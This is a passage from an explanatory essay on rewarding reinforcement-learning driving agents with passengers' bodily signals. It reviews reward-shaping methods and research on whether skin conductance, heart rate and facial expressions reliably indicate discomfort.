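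The potential can still give the agent a negative signal before it hits a wall, which the weighted sum could not do. If a turn towards a wall lowers the predicted calm from 0.8 to 0.2, the agent immediately loses 0.602. Turning away again earns 0.592, so swerving back and forth gains nothing. McDuff and Kapoor cited Ng and colleagues' paper but did not try the potential form.

The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for some learning methods, adding a potential has the same effect as giving the agent better or worse starting estimates of each action's value. A good potential gives the agent better starting estimates, which experience gradually overwrites. Müller and Kudenko used the best possible values as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid and varied the agents' starting estimates. Agents whose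 estimates started at zero learned quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps.

Slow signals are a particular problem for this method. Müller and Kudenko show that when potentials are positive, a small enough improvement earns a penalty because of the discount. If calm rose steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 over 100 steps, the agent would receive a small penalty at every step. Subtracting a constant from the potentials can correct this, but it can also distort the reward at the end of an episode. Errors in the pulse network, typically 0.1 or more, could also hide such small changes, unless neighbouring frames had nearly the same error.

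Forbes and colleagues offer another way to keep the original goal. Their method gives the agent a bonus as usual, then subtracts all of it, adjusted for discounting, by the end of the episode. It works for bonuses that do not depend on the agent's later actions. In two small simulated worlds, the method kept agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training.

### A weight that shrinks

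McDuff and Kapoor also tried reducing the weight on calm during training. The weight was $1/N$ in episode $N$, so calm had all the weight in episode 1, half in episode 2 and about 1% by episode 95. On the speed task, these cars drove for longer before crashing than cars with a constant $\lambda$ of 0.25. McDuff and Kapoor attribute this to the cars optimizing for safety at the start and quickly learning not to crash.

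In the parking example, this schedule makes standing still the best policy only in episode 1, because $\lambda$ is already 0.5 in episode 2. By episode 95, calm could only decide between policies that are almost equally good at the task. Dividing the reward by $\lambda$ leaves the optimal policy unchanged and gives $r + \tilde r/94$. Calm therefore adds at most 0.011 per step, or about 1.1 over an endless drive, compared with 80 from the task.

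The longer episodes are surprising because, late in training, these cars had almost the same goal as the ordinary DQN, whose episodes had not grown much longer. Early caution may have had a lasting effect on the network. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), which analyses a different bonus that also shrinks during training, notes that removing the bonus restores the true return but does not undo earlier changes to the agent's parameters.

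The size of the crash penalty may also have contributed. With a constant $\lambda$ of 0.25, the penalty is 2.5. With the shrinking weight on calm, it is 0 in episode 1, 5 in episode 2 and 9 in episode 10. The other task rewards grow in proportion, so the crash penalty stays the same relative to the reward for speed, but larger rewards can change how a neural network learns.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) presents a more careful version of this idea. The agent learns the value of each action from the task reward alone, and separately learns how well each action fits outside advice. The advice influences which action the agent chooses, but its weight falls steadily to exactly zero. Good advice sped up learning in a grid world and a pole-balancing task. In a small test problem, the agent found the optimal policy even with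 bad advice.

The best schedule in that test problem removed bad advice after 5 episodes and good advice after 50, the shortest and longest periods the team tried. So a designer using pulse as advice would need some idea of how good that advice was before choosing a schedule.

### When the goal should change

A changed goal is an error if the designer wanted the passenger's pulse only as a warning of collisions. Suppose a passenger dreads tunnels, and the car learns to take a ten-minute detour around a safe one. The detour wastes time if the car's task is only to arrive quickly without crashing, but it may be the right choice if the task includes the passenger's comfort.

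*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) draws this distinction for driving rewards in general. Some parts of a reward measure outcomes that people care about, such as collisions, fuel costs and the passenger's experience. It can be worth doing slightly worse on one of these outcomes to do better on another. Other parts, such as a bonus for staying in the centre of the lane, only encourage behaviour that usually helps. An agent that pursues those too strongly can make the drive worse overall.

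If comfort is an outcome people care about, using calm as a potential would be a mistake, because the potential terms cancel and leave comfort out of the goal. Many designers of driving rewards already leave comfort out. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, list nine publications whose rewards have no comfort term, and they found no established standard for measuring comfort in a reward. Other designers penalize strong acceleration or sudden changes in it. A bodily signal might capture discomfort that these measures miss.

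Rewarding a self-driving car for passenger comfort can conflict with safety. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that this may happen when a reward penalizes hard braking, and a reward for keeping passengers calm could have the same effect if emergency stops alarm them. The penalty for a crash has to be large enough that the car still brakes hard in an emergency.

Preserving the original goal is worthwhile only if that goal was sensible. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine published reward functions they could test gave the crashing car the higher score. The parking example has the same flaw if the crash penalty is 10, because driving for thirteen steps and then crashing earns a total of 0.4 before discounting, more than never moving. A potential would preserve this flaw. A weighted sum could hide it by making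 parking more attractive, but raising the crash penalty would fix it directly.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a severe crash penalty can teach an unskilled agent never to move. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. McDuff and Kapoor's method happens to do this too, because the crash penalty grows from 0 to nearly 10 as the weight on the reward for calm shrinks.

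A designer who makes comfort part of the goal must also decide how much weight to give it. At $\lambda = 0.25$, one unit of calm counts as much as three units of task reward. McDuff and Kapoor favoured this value for its effect on training, but that effect does not show how much speed a passenger would give up for a calmer ride. The same $\lambda$ also sets a different trade-off for each person, because McDuff and Kapoor rescaled each driver's pulse separately. Passengers could help set the weight by choosing between a quick journey and a calmer one that takes five minutes longer.

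## Does a rise in arousal mean alarm, pleasure or effort?

A rise in arousal can mean alarm, pleasure or effort, and a sensor on the finger rarely shows which. Rewarding a car for keeping its passenger calm makes sense only if sweaty palms or a narrow pulse mean that the passenger dislikes the ride. But people also sweat when they are delighted, concentrating or in a heated room. Penalizing arousal therefore works best where the agent's choices affect how alarmed a person is but hardly affect how pleased they are or how hard they are concentrating.

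### From fear to sweat and back

In *Inferring Psychological Significance From Physiological Signals* (1990), Cacioppo and Tassinary describe the common mistake of inferring a psychological state from a bodily signal just because that state produces the signal. Fear raises skin conductance, but so do other things, so a rise doesn't by itself show fear. Whether we can infer the cause from a signal depends on the signal's specificity, which is how far it responds to one cause and not to others.

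Bayes' rule shows how weak the backward inference can be. Suppose a car ride contains a threat in 5% of moments. The passenger's skin conductance responds in 80% of those moments and in 20% of all other moments. In 1,000 moments there are then 50 threats, which produce 40 responses, and 950 harmless moments, which produce 190. The chance that a response signals a threat is

$$P(\text{threat}\mid\text{response}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.95} = \frac{40}{230} \approx 0.17$$

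Only about 17% of the passenger's responses are to threats, although the passenger reacts to four threats in five. Threats are so rare that even a modest rate of reactions to harmless moments produces more responses than threats do.

That would ruin an alarm that stopped the car at every response. A learning agent can tolerate it better, because it learns from averages and doesn't have to classify each moment correctly. Suppose an agent receives a penalty for every response and can choose between three routes:

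| Route | Moments with a threat | Harmless moments with a response | All moments with a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 20% | 23% |
| Safe and dull | 1% | 20% | 20.6% |
| Safe and scenic | 1% | 30% | 30.5% |

The agent rightly prefers the dull route to the ordinary one, though the difference is small and would take many rides to detect. It ranks the scenic route last, though that route is as safe as the dull one and the passenger may love the view. Reactions to harmless moments mislead the agent when its choices change how often they happen. Otherwise they only slow its learning.

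### Pleasant and unpleasant pictures

Psychologists have studied this problem for decades by showing people photographs. In *Looking at pictures*, Lang and colleagues (1993) showed each participant 21 colour pictures for six seconds each, and recorded skin conductance, heart rate and the activity of the muscles used in frowning and smiling. Participants also rated how pleasant and arousing they found each picture. Very pleasant and very unpleasant pictures tended to be more arousing than those in between.

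The skin response, averaged over the participants, rose steadily with the arousal rating (correlation 0.81). Within individuals, the correlation was positive for 77% but statistically significant for only 33%. An agent that learned from one person's reactions to twenty or so events could easily miss the relationship.

Skin conductance also rose with unpleasantness in this experiment (a correlation of about 0.5), although it had not in a pilot sample. With these pictures, a penalty on skin conductance would have fallen somewhat more heavily on the unpleasant ones, but it would also have fallen on the interesting ones. When participants could choose how long to look, they tended to spend longer on arousing pictures, as *Looking at pictures* also reports. A slideshow program that learned to keep skin conductance low might therefore drop the pictures its viewers most wanted to see.

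Bradley and colleagues (2001), in *Emotion and motivation I*, compared responses to different kinds of pictures. Scenes of threat, violent death and erotica produced the largest skin responses, so a reward based on skin conductance alone would be about the same for an attacker as for a lover. These three kinds of pictures also slowed the heart most, so adding heart rate would not have distinguished them either.

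### Does each emotion have its own bodily pattern?

Researchers disagree about whether fear and joy produce different combinations of bodily changes. If they do, a designer with enough sensors could penalize a learning agent for fear but not for joy.

*Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion* (Kreibig, 2010) reviewed 134 publications and concluded that the body's autonomic responses differ considerably between emotions. Fear and anger share many responses, for example, but the overall resistance of the blood vessels usually rises in anger and falls in fear. Disgust at something dirty and amusement have similar effects on breathing and on the parasympathetic control of the heart, but different effects on how forcefully the heart contracts.

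A cheap finger sensor can't detect most of the differences Kreibig found. Skin conductance rose in nearly every emotion in the review, pleasant or unpleasant. It fell only in contentment, relief, sadness without crying, and the acute sadness of a loss that has already happened. A music player rewarded for lowering skin conductance could therefore succeed by making its listener either content or sad.

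Heart rate doesn't reliably separate alarm from pleasure either. It rose in anger, most kinds of fear, happiness and joy, and fell in contentment, affection and fear of an imminent threat. An agent rewarded for slowing its passenger's heart could therefore earn its highest reward when the passenger is most frightened.

A meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues (2018) could not confirm that emotions such as fear, disgust and sadness produce distinct bodily patterns, according to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*. The idea that they do is sometimes called the fingerprints hypothesis. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* explains that real fingerprints vary with sweat and pressure but are still distinctive enough to identify a person. For the hypothesis to hold, an emotion would need a bodily pattern that is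 similarly recognizable from one occasion to the next.

Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Kreibig recorded the most typical direction of change for each emotion, not its size. Fear and anger can differ in their typical directions and still overlap so much that nobody could identify either from a single recording. The typical direction also depends on how the experimenters produced the emotion. Heart rate usually rose with happiness but fell in several studies that used pictures or film clips. It generally fell when people looked at erotic material or food and rose when they imagined it.

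A reward designer needs to know whether an agent can identify the cause of a signal from the signal itself, and on this question the sceptics have the better case. Even if Kreibig is right about the patterns, the review doesn't support a reward based on one signal. Kreibig criticizes studies that rely only on heart rate and skin conductance, which the review calls "convenience measures," and found 23 such studies among the 134 publications.

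### Music and enjoyment

Music is a useful test because people seek it out for pleasure, and some of it is both exciting and enjoyable. In *Psychophysiological Correlates of Emotion During Music Perception*, Kelly, Jahanian Najafabadi and Shams (2025) played 28 obscure instrumental excerpts to 29 students. Seven excerpts came from each of the four combinations of pleasant or unpleasant and high or low arousal. After each one, the students rated how they felt on scales from −100 to 100.

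The researchers combined five measures: skin conductance level, the range of the brief skin responses, heart rate variability, breathing rate and the pulse signal. Together these explained 2.4% of the variation in rated arousal and 3.6% in rated pleasantness. The brief skin responses varied slightly more during music listeners found pleasant, so a music player penalised for this variation would, if anything, have moved towards music its listeners liked less.

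The combined analysis may hide a stronger link because it treated every excerpt as an independent observation, although each student supplied up to 28. About 86% of the variation in skin conductance level came from differences between students, and only 0.3% from differences between songs. Subtracting each student's average would help, but songs would still account for only about 2% of the remaining variation. By contrast, songs accounted for about a third of the variation in rated arousal, and differences between students for under 3%. A designer who wants to know which music excites people would therefore learn far more from their ratings than from their skin conductance level.

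The body's strongest reaction doesn't always match what people find most arousing. NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, reports in *Researchers Quantify Intensity of Emotional Response to Sound, Images and Touch* that touch set off the largest immediate activity in the skin signal, while people most often rated sounds as highly arousing. A statistical model that estimated arousal from the same recordings also ranked sound first, but overall its estimates agreed only modestly with the participants' ratings. A designer who penalized the raw response would discourage a vibrating seat more than a blaring horn.

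### Winning and just missing in Candy Crush

In a game, a single move can separate success from frustration. *The Candy Crush Sweet Tooth* (Larche, Musielak and Dixon, 2016) studied 60 experienced players of Candy Crush, a puzzle game in which players line up matching sweets to finish each level in a limited number of moves. Each person played about eight games. The study compared wins, ordinary losses and near-misses, in which the player ran out of moves one to three moves short of finishing.

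Players' heart rates were higher in the last 30 seconds before a win or near-miss than before an ordinary loss, and did not differ reliably between wins and near-misses. Yet players found near-misses the most frustrating outcome and wins by far the least frustrating. A game trained with a penalty for high heart rate would learn to avoid close finishes, including those that players win.

The timing of the measurements limits what they show about frustration. The 30 seconds ended when the result appeared, so they covered the tension before it but not the triumph or disappointment afterwards. A player about to win and a player about to fall just short are in nearly the same position, so it would be surprising if their hearts responded differently. Slot machines provide better evidence on reactions to the result. Larche and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which both wins and near-misses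 triggered larger skin responses than ordinary losses.

In Candy Crush, skin conductance showed a different pattern from heart rate. It rose more before wins than before near-misses, and did not distinguish near-misses from ordinary losses. A penalty on this rise would have discouraged winning. However, Larche and colleagues trust the heart rate results more, because they suspect that players' swipes on the screen affected the skin recordings.

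Knowing that players are frustrated doesn't settle what the reward should be, either. Players disliked near-misses but reported a stronger urge to continue after them than after ordinary losses. Near-misses are therefore bad if "preference" means what people enjoy, but may be good if it means what they choose to do next.

### Do sweaty palms warn of a bad bet?

The best-known case for treating arousal as a warning comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which players draw from four decks without being told how the payoffs differ. Each card pays $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two. The $100 decks also contain occasional losses so heavy that players lose a net $250 for every ten cards, while ten cards from a $50 deck gain them a net $250.

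Bechara and colleagues (1997) measured skin conductance in the seconds before each choice and found that healthy players began to show larger responses before drawing from the bad decks. As Stocco and Fum (2007) recount, the players then moved to the good decks before they could explain how the game worked. Bechara and colleagues interpreted the responses as warnings that guided the players without their awareness. The result became central evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis, which Dunn and colleagues describe as the idea that emotional signals from the body help regulate decisions under uncertainty.

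If that reading is right, a person's skin conductance could be a useful reward signal, because an agent could learn from it that a choice is bad before the person could say so.

But the bad decks also had larger wins and losses than the good ones, so the players might have sweated because more money was at stake. Tomb and colleagues (2002) separated the two explanations by changing the payoffs so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. The larger skin responses then came before the good choices.

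An agent that avoided any deck that made the player sweat would make money in the first game and lose money in the second, because this strategy works only when the high-stakes decks are also the bad ones.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that a large response before a good choice could also be useful, since bodily signals may encourage a choice as well as discourage it. This might answer the objection to the hypothesis, but it doesn't solve the problem for a reward that penalizes arousal. If the same response can favor either taking a card or leaving it, the agent needs another source of information to decide between them.

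McDuff and Kapoor's driving maze was closer to Bechara's version. Driving through a tight gap between walls risked a crash and offered no large prize, so high stakes and danger mostly coincided. On a racetrack, the fastest line through a corner is also the most nerve-racking, so penalizing the driver's arousal could teach the car to avoid that line and lose races.

### Effort, speech and heat

Arousal can also rise with little or no emotion. Movement raises heart rate because the muscles need more blood. Speech changes breathing, which affects the heart's rhythm. Heat is enough to raise arousal, and so is mental arithmetic, as in the filming experiment by McDuff and colleagues.

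To rule out finger movement as the cause of a faster heart rate, Larche and colleagues compared players' heart rates during Candy Crush with their heart rates while tracing a moving dot with a finger, which requires similar movements. The players' hearts beat faster during the game, which the researchers attributed to excitement. But planning moves in a puzzle takes much more thought than following a dot, so concentration could also explain the difference.

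Effort may be hard to separate from emotion even in principle. Kreibig discusses a proposal that skin conductance reflects preparation for action. That would explain why it falls in sadness, relief and contentment, when the outcome has already happened and there is nothing left to do. On this account, a driver's palms sweat in a narrow gap because the driver is preparing to steer, which a passenger doesn't need to do.

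These causes mislead the agent most when they coincide with its choices. Suppose a commuter makes difficult work calls only on the motorway, because the ride is smooth enough to concentrate. The recordings will show high arousal on motorways, so a car that learns from them to lower arousal may switch to bumpy back roads, where the commuter gives up on working and arousal falls.

### Can a designer make the signal more specific?

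Designers mainly answer these objections by restricting the setting, supplying context, adding a signal that carries valence, or combining several signals. Each approach changes a number in the earlier Bayes example. The table shows what each could achieve under favourable assumptions.

| Change to the example | Chance that a response signals a threat |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| A setting with threats in 30% of moments | 63% |
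| Context that cuts responses to harmless moments from 20% to 5% | 46% |
| A frown too, six times as likely with a threat as with a harmless response | 56% |
| A second signal with the same rates and independent errors | 46% |
| A second signal that always rises with the first | 17% |

**Restricting the setting** helps most in this example and is the easiest to arrange. Cacioppo and Tassinary distinguished signals that identify a psychological state everywhere from those that do so only in a particular context. A signal of the second kind is enough for an agent that never leaves that context. McDuff and Kapoor's maze had no views, phone calls or passengers to chat with, so fewer pleasant or irrelevant causes of arousal could be mistaken for a reaction to the walls.

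The signal's meaning may change when the agent moves to a new setting. Liu and Ning tested skin-conductance stress detectors on data from different studies. They identified ecological validity, or how closely the recording conditions resemble ordinary life, as a key factor in whether a detector worked on another study's data.

Extra sensors can provide context. An accelerometer detects movement, a microphone detects speech and a thermometer detects heat, so software can ignore responses with an obvious harmless cause, such as a passenger reaching for a bag. But a strict filter would also discard the clearest signs of alarm, because when a passenger screams and grabs the door handle, the sensors register speech and movement.

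A reward predictor supplies context in another way. When its only input is the road, the effect of a passenger's phone calls averages out over enough varied recordings. This does not solve the motorway problem, because there the calls are correlated with the road, and it cannot remove pleasure that comes from the scene itself. A predictor trained on the scenic route would correctly learn that the view raises arousal.

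**Adding a signal that carries valence** addresses the confusion between alarm and pleasure most directly. When Lang and colleagues analysed all their measures together, they fell into two groups. Skin conductance went with ratings of arousal and interest, while the facial muscles and heart rate went with ratings of pleasantness. A designer could therefore punish arousal only when the person also frowns. (McDuff and Kapoor's later rewards based on smiles use the face too.)

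Facial activity is a better valence signal than heart rate. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* lists heart rate among the measures specific to valence, but in Kreibig's review it rose in both joy and anger, and in Candy Crush it was similar before wins and near-misses. But Lang and colleagues warn that facial activity does not always follow pleasantness in a simple way, and people can smile out of politeness or frown in concentration.

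The startle reflex can also help distinguish pleasant from unpleasant arousal. People blink harder at a sudden stimulus while looking at something unpleasant than while looking at something pleasant. This measure works in a laboratory, but it is impractical in a car because the system would have to keep startling the passengers.

The time people take to press the next button may be a more practical way to tell whether arousal is pleasant or unpleasant, which skin conductance alone doesn't show. An ordinary log can record it. In Candy Crush, players waited about 12 seconds to move on after a win and under 2 seconds after a near-miss. Some of the wait after a win was for the animation to finish, but the difference was still far larger than any in the heart rate data. Larche and colleagues describe a similar pattern in slot machine play, where a large skin response suggests pleasure if a long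 pause follows and frustration if the pause is short.

Kreibig recommends **combining several bodily signals**, which can work in principle, but only if their errors differ. Skin conductance and pulse amplitude both depend on sympathetic activity, so a beautiful view or a hard sum can change both, and the second sensor then adds little information. In Kelly and colleagues' study, even five signals together explained under 4% of the variation in how pleasant listeners found the music.

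Liu and Ning report that extra signals improve accuracy only marginally in stress detection too, and that skin conductance alone has matched or beaten its combination with heart and pulse recordings. But even a detector that separates stress from rest perfectly can classify delight as stress if its training data contain only those two states. Liu and Ning distinguish harmful distress from "eustress", the kind of stress that improves performance. A designer who wants a reward to punish only distress would need recordings of people who were highly aroused and enjoying it, labelled as such.

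## Would passengers' bodies on real roads supply a usable reward?

Passengers' bodies supply a signal in real cars, but it is probably too crude to teach a car to drive. Skin conductance can distinguish an aggressive ride from a gentle one. It is much worse at showing which manoeuvre bothered the passenger, and it can stay flat while the car does something dangerous. The signal was easier to learn from in McDuff and Kapoor's simulated maze, because the drivers had almost nothing to react to except the walls.

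### Drivers on public roads

Researchers measured stress in real traffic long before anyone used it to reward a simulated car. In *Detecting Stress During Real-World Driving Tasks Using Physiological Sensors* (2005), Healey and Picard found that skin conductance was the most sensitive measure, followed by heart rate and its variability. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* (2022), Stapel, Gentner and Happee also found that skin conductance worked best, but their results are discouraging for its use as a reward.

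Thirty participants drove a Toyota Corolla for about an hour on Dutch roads, partly by hand and partly with systems that controlled the car's speed and helped steer. Sensors recorded skin conductance at the foot, heart rate and, for 20 of the drivers, pupil size. The drivers squeezed a small sensor with their thumb whenever they felt at risk.

On average, skin conductance rose when drivers reported risk and when they braked hard. It rose most when the car was less than three seconds from a collision. Reported risk peaked 2.35 seconds before the hardest braking, and the skin response followed about a second after that peak, while the braking was still building up. This timing is encouraging because it suggests that the drivers' skin reacted to the danger they saw and not to the jolt of braking.

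At least a quarter of the individual events of every kind produced no skin response. When drivers reported risk, the median skin response was 0.29 microsiemens, but about a quarter of uneventful moments also produced a response at least that large. Heart rate and pupil size showed no response to reported risk.

Stapel and colleagues then trained a neural network to recognise risky events from ten seconds of all three signals. It flagged 58.6% of the risky events, but also 36.3% of the uneventful moments. If 5% of moments were risky, as in the earlier Bayes example, only about 8% of its flags would be correct. Poor labels may explain some of these errors, since half the drivers sometimes forgot to squeeze the sensor and half sometimes squeezed it late. The team thought the signals' lack of specificity was a more likely explanation.

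### People being driven

Passengers don't have to steer, so less of their arousal should come from effort, but they also can't brake. In *Passenger Response to Driving Style in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Dillen varied how a real automated car accelerated and how closely it followed the car ahead. Stops produced stronger bodily responses than other events. A car close in front raised skin conductance, heart rate and the eye measures, and made the 20 passengers more sensitive to acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). Skin conductance also helped predict how comfortable and anxious they said they were.

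Experiments in simulators have been less consistent. For *Physiological correlates of discomfort in automated driving* (2019), Beggiato, Hartwich and Krems took 40 people aged 25 to 84 on three automated trips. Passengers' hearts slowed in the uncomfortable situations, the opposite of what would be expected from most research on stress. *Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's in-vehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles* (Bhide, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) reports that Beggiato's team attributed this to a brief slowing of the heart when a person prepares to act. The result fits Kreibig's review, in which the heart also slowed when people feared an imminent threat.

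In an earlier experiment by the same team, the simulated car approached a slower truck at 100 km/h and began to brake only nine metres behind it. Passengers' pupils widened, but Bhide and colleagues report no significant relationship between skin conductance level and discomfort. Loose wristbands and hand movements may have hidden a relationship. The review also describes an experiment by Karjanto and colleagues in which an assertive driving style made passengers more uncomfortable than a defensive one, but heart rate and heart rate variability did not differ between the two styles.

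Adding the passenger's facial expression may not help in a car, although it could in principle separate alarm from pleasure. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) bases the finding in its title on 32 participants' rides in a simulated car. They felt uncomfortable when the car cornered and braked, then relieved or even pleased as the ride went on.

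The most informative test is in Scharringa's *Perceived Comfort and Safety in Automated Driving based on Physiological Signals* (2025). On a closed track in Germany, 32 passengers rode in a car that a professional driver controlled as if it were automated. They passed pedestrians and roadworks, and followed another car after it cut in front of them. Each passenger rode two calm laps and two aggressive ones, and rated comfort and safety on five-point scales.

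A neural network given only skin conductance correctly classified driving as calm or aggressive in 88.6% of the 30-second recordings, including those of passengers left out of its training data. Across all laps, a higher peak in the skin response went with lower comfort (a correlation of −0.36). But when Scharringa analysed the calm and aggressive laps separately, nearly all such correlations largely disappeared, perhaps partly because ratings vary less within one style. This is still a problem for a learning agent, because once it has stopped driving aggressively, it has to choose between manoeuvres that differ only slightly.

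### A separate model for each passenger

People differ so much in how they sweat and in what they call comfortable that a model may have to learn each passenger separately. Scharringa tested this by adjusting the network with a few pairs of recordings from the new passenger, each pair covering calm and aggressive driving in the same situation.

| Input to the network | Exact comfort rating, new passenger | After one pair | After four pairs |
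|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 30.3% | 47.6% | 58.1% |
| The car's motion | 39.4% | 47.0% | 53.3% |
| Both | 34.5% | 48.1% | 50.8% |

Skin conductance predicted a new passenger's ratings worse than always guessing the most common rating, which was right 38.7% of the time. It also did worse than the car's speed, acceleration and jerk, and adding it to those measurements did not improve the predictions.

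Skin conductance overtook the motion data after four pairs, but its lead is about as large as the variation between test groups. Much of the improvement may have nothing to do with the body. Both inputs reached about 47% after a single pair, as one would expect if the network had mainly learned whether the passenger tends to answer "comfortable" or "very comfortable". Always guessing each passenger's usual rating would be a harder baseline to beat.

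*Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from personal models. Four men supervised a partly automated Toyota Prius on public highways while a wristband recorded skin conductance, pulse, temperature and movement. Models trained on one driver classified that driver's awareness into four levels with 92.7% accuracy. When the team trained on three drivers and tested on the fourth, accuracy fell to about 54%.

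The personal figure is probably too high. Each recording lasted 30 seconds and began three seconds after the previous one, so consecutive recordings shared 90% of their data, yet the team split them at random between training and testing. The wristband also recorded hand movements, and some scenarios required drivers to take their hands off the wheel, so the models may have detected hand position instead of awareness. Even an accurate model of awareness wouldn't show whether a car should drive differently, because an alert driver may be enjoying the ride.

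### From detection to reward

Using a bodily signal as a reward is more demanding than using it to detect that something is wrong, because the car has to learn which manoeuvres to avoid. The response must therefore follow a particular manoeuvre, and a rise must reliably indicate discomfort. Skin conductance comes close to meeting the first requirement when a driver brakes hard. Heart rate doesn't meet the second, because it rose during hard braking on Dutch roads but fell during uncomfortable approaches in the simulator.

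The car also needs many examples. Suppose the network that Stapel and colleagues trained supplied the reward, and that one manoeuvre always felt risky while another never did. The network would flag 59% of the first and 36% of the second, and with about 40 examples of each, that difference would equal two standard errors. If the first manoeuvre felt risky only one time in ten, the difference would shrink to about two percentage points, and the car would need almost 4,000 examples of each. The passengers on the German track supplied at most 20 recordings each.

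A live reward is therefore unrealistic for a single passenger's car. A reward predictor could instead be trained on many people's rides, and suitable recordings are starting to appear. In *TRUCE-AV*, Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025) recorded heart rate and gaze from 31 people in a simulated automated car, along with continuous comfort ratings and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles.

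These vehicle studies measured passengers' bodily signals, but none used them to train or tune a driving policy. Scharringa suggests using skin conductance to trigger a change of driving style during the ride, but did not test whether this would make passengers more comfortable. Zhuang and colleagues came closer to a real test by training simulated cars, but those cars learned from brain recordings.

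### What would the body add to jerk and headway?

Driving agents can already learn comfort from rewards that engineers write by hand. Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car that passengers can ask to drive fast, drive comfortably or stop. The core of its comfort reward is

$$2f_{\text{TTC}} + 1.5f_{H} - j^2$$

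The first term depends on the time to collision, which is the gap to the car in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. $f_{\text{TTC}}$ equals $\log(t/2)$ when that time $t$ is below two seconds and zero otherwise, so the penalty grows without limit as a collision approaches. The second term depends on the headway, the time the car needs to reach the leading car's current position. The last term penalizes the square of the jerk $j$. Further terms cover speed, traffic rules and collisions.

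In 25 test runs, the comfort agent had no collisions and an average jerk of only 0.2 m/s³. It drove at 4.4 m/s, almost as fast as the agent trained for speed (4.5 m/s).

No passenger took part, so nobody knows whether the ride was comfortable. Braoui and colleagues fitted the headway term to 1,341 recordings of people following other cars, so it rewards the gaps that people usually leave. The term equals 0.99 at a headway of 1.3 seconds and 0.14 at three seconds. It equals 0.57 at both 0.8 and two seconds, though a passenger would probably find 0.8 seconds less comfortable.

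Bodily signals could help correct such choices, but the car's data already contains much of what they measure. On the German track, the peak skin response had a correlation of 0.65 with the strongest sideways jerk and 0.58 with the strongest forward acceleration or braking. An accelerometer measures jerk and acceleration more cheaply, and it works equally well for every passenger.

Bodily signals may be more useful for showing how these causes combine. Dillen found that a car close in front strengthened the effect of other driving parameters on passengers' responses. The reward above, however, penalizes a jerk equally on an empty road and behind a truck. An engineer could add a term that increases the penalty for jerk at short headways, and use recordings from a few dozen passengers to decide the size of the increase. The finished car would then need no sensors on its passengers. Comfort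 ratings might be a simpler way to set the penalty, so the recordings would be worth collecting only if they worked better than ratings.

### A calm passenger in a car that follows too closely

At 100 km/h, a gap of 0.8 seconds is about 22 metres. While both cars keep the same speed, the gap isn't closing, so the time to collision gives no warning. If the car in front brakes to a stop and the one behind brakes equally hard but starts one second later, the rear car travels an extra 28 metres and hits the car in front. An automated system may react faster than that, but a shorter gap still leaves it less room for error.

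The drivers in the Dutch experiment hardly reacted to the danger of following too closely. Headways under 0.8 seconds produced no measurable change in skin conductance, heart rate or pupil size, and drivers reported risk in only 3.2% of them. On quiet motorways, the car's automatic distance control reduced these short headways from about 81 an hour to 11. A reward based on the drivers' bodily signals would not have reflected that reduction.

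Most of those short headways occurred while people were driving the car themselves, and a driver who chose the gap may be calmer about it than a passenger would be. Dillen's passengers did react when the car in front was close. Nobody has shown that passengers stay relaxed while an automated car tailgates, though someone looking at a phone might.

A bodily reward could discourage tailgating indirectly. Short gaps lead to hard braking, which raises skin conductance, so an agent could learn to leave longer gaps. This works only if the cars ahead brake suddenly often enough during training, because a pile-up that happens once in many thousands of hours adds almost nothing to a passenger's average arousal.

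The gap also shouldn't depend on who is in the car. On the German track, passengers aged 18 to 34 had the strongest skin responses and felt the least safe, and people who distrusted automated vehicles gave lower ratings. A car tuned to passengers' bodily responses would keep a larger gap for a nervous passenger than for a trusting one, even though the same crash would hurt both. Engineers should set the minimum gap from reaction times and braking distances, and use passengers' reactions only to help choose among gaps that are already safe.

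## What changes when agents are rewarded for pleasure or excitement instead of calm?

A simulated car travelled about a tenth farther per attempt when it steered towards views likely to make people smile than when it steered towards calming views. It crashed about as often either way. Excitement has worked less well as a reward. Game-playing agents that sought the highest possible arousal drove off the track or never left the starting area. They did much better when they imitated the arousal of expert players, probably because they learned from it how fast experts drive.

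### Steering towards a smile

Dean Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor released the smile experiment in 2019 and revised it in 2021. They argued that a reward based on the fight-or-flight response helps an agent avoid disasters but does not particularly encourage it to explore. Pleasure might encourage exploration, because research on education links it to interest and curiosity.

Five drivers, four men and one woman, each spent about 11 minutes in a simulated maze with no goal other than to explore it. A webcam filmed their faces, and software estimated the probability that they were smiling in each frame. In an earlier validation on similar videos, the software's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with human coders' scores. A neural network then learned to predict the smile score from the driver's view of the maze, using about 64,000 frames.

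Zadok and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to maximize the predicted smiles, because it would have needed a very large number of attempts. They first trained a policy by imitation, on 50,000 pictures paired with a human driver's steering. For a view $x$, this policy gives a probability $f(x,a)$ to each of five steering angles $a$. The smile network scores the view in each of the five directions, and the car chooses

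$$a^* = \arg\max_a\,[\,f(x,a) + w\,h(x,a)\,]$$

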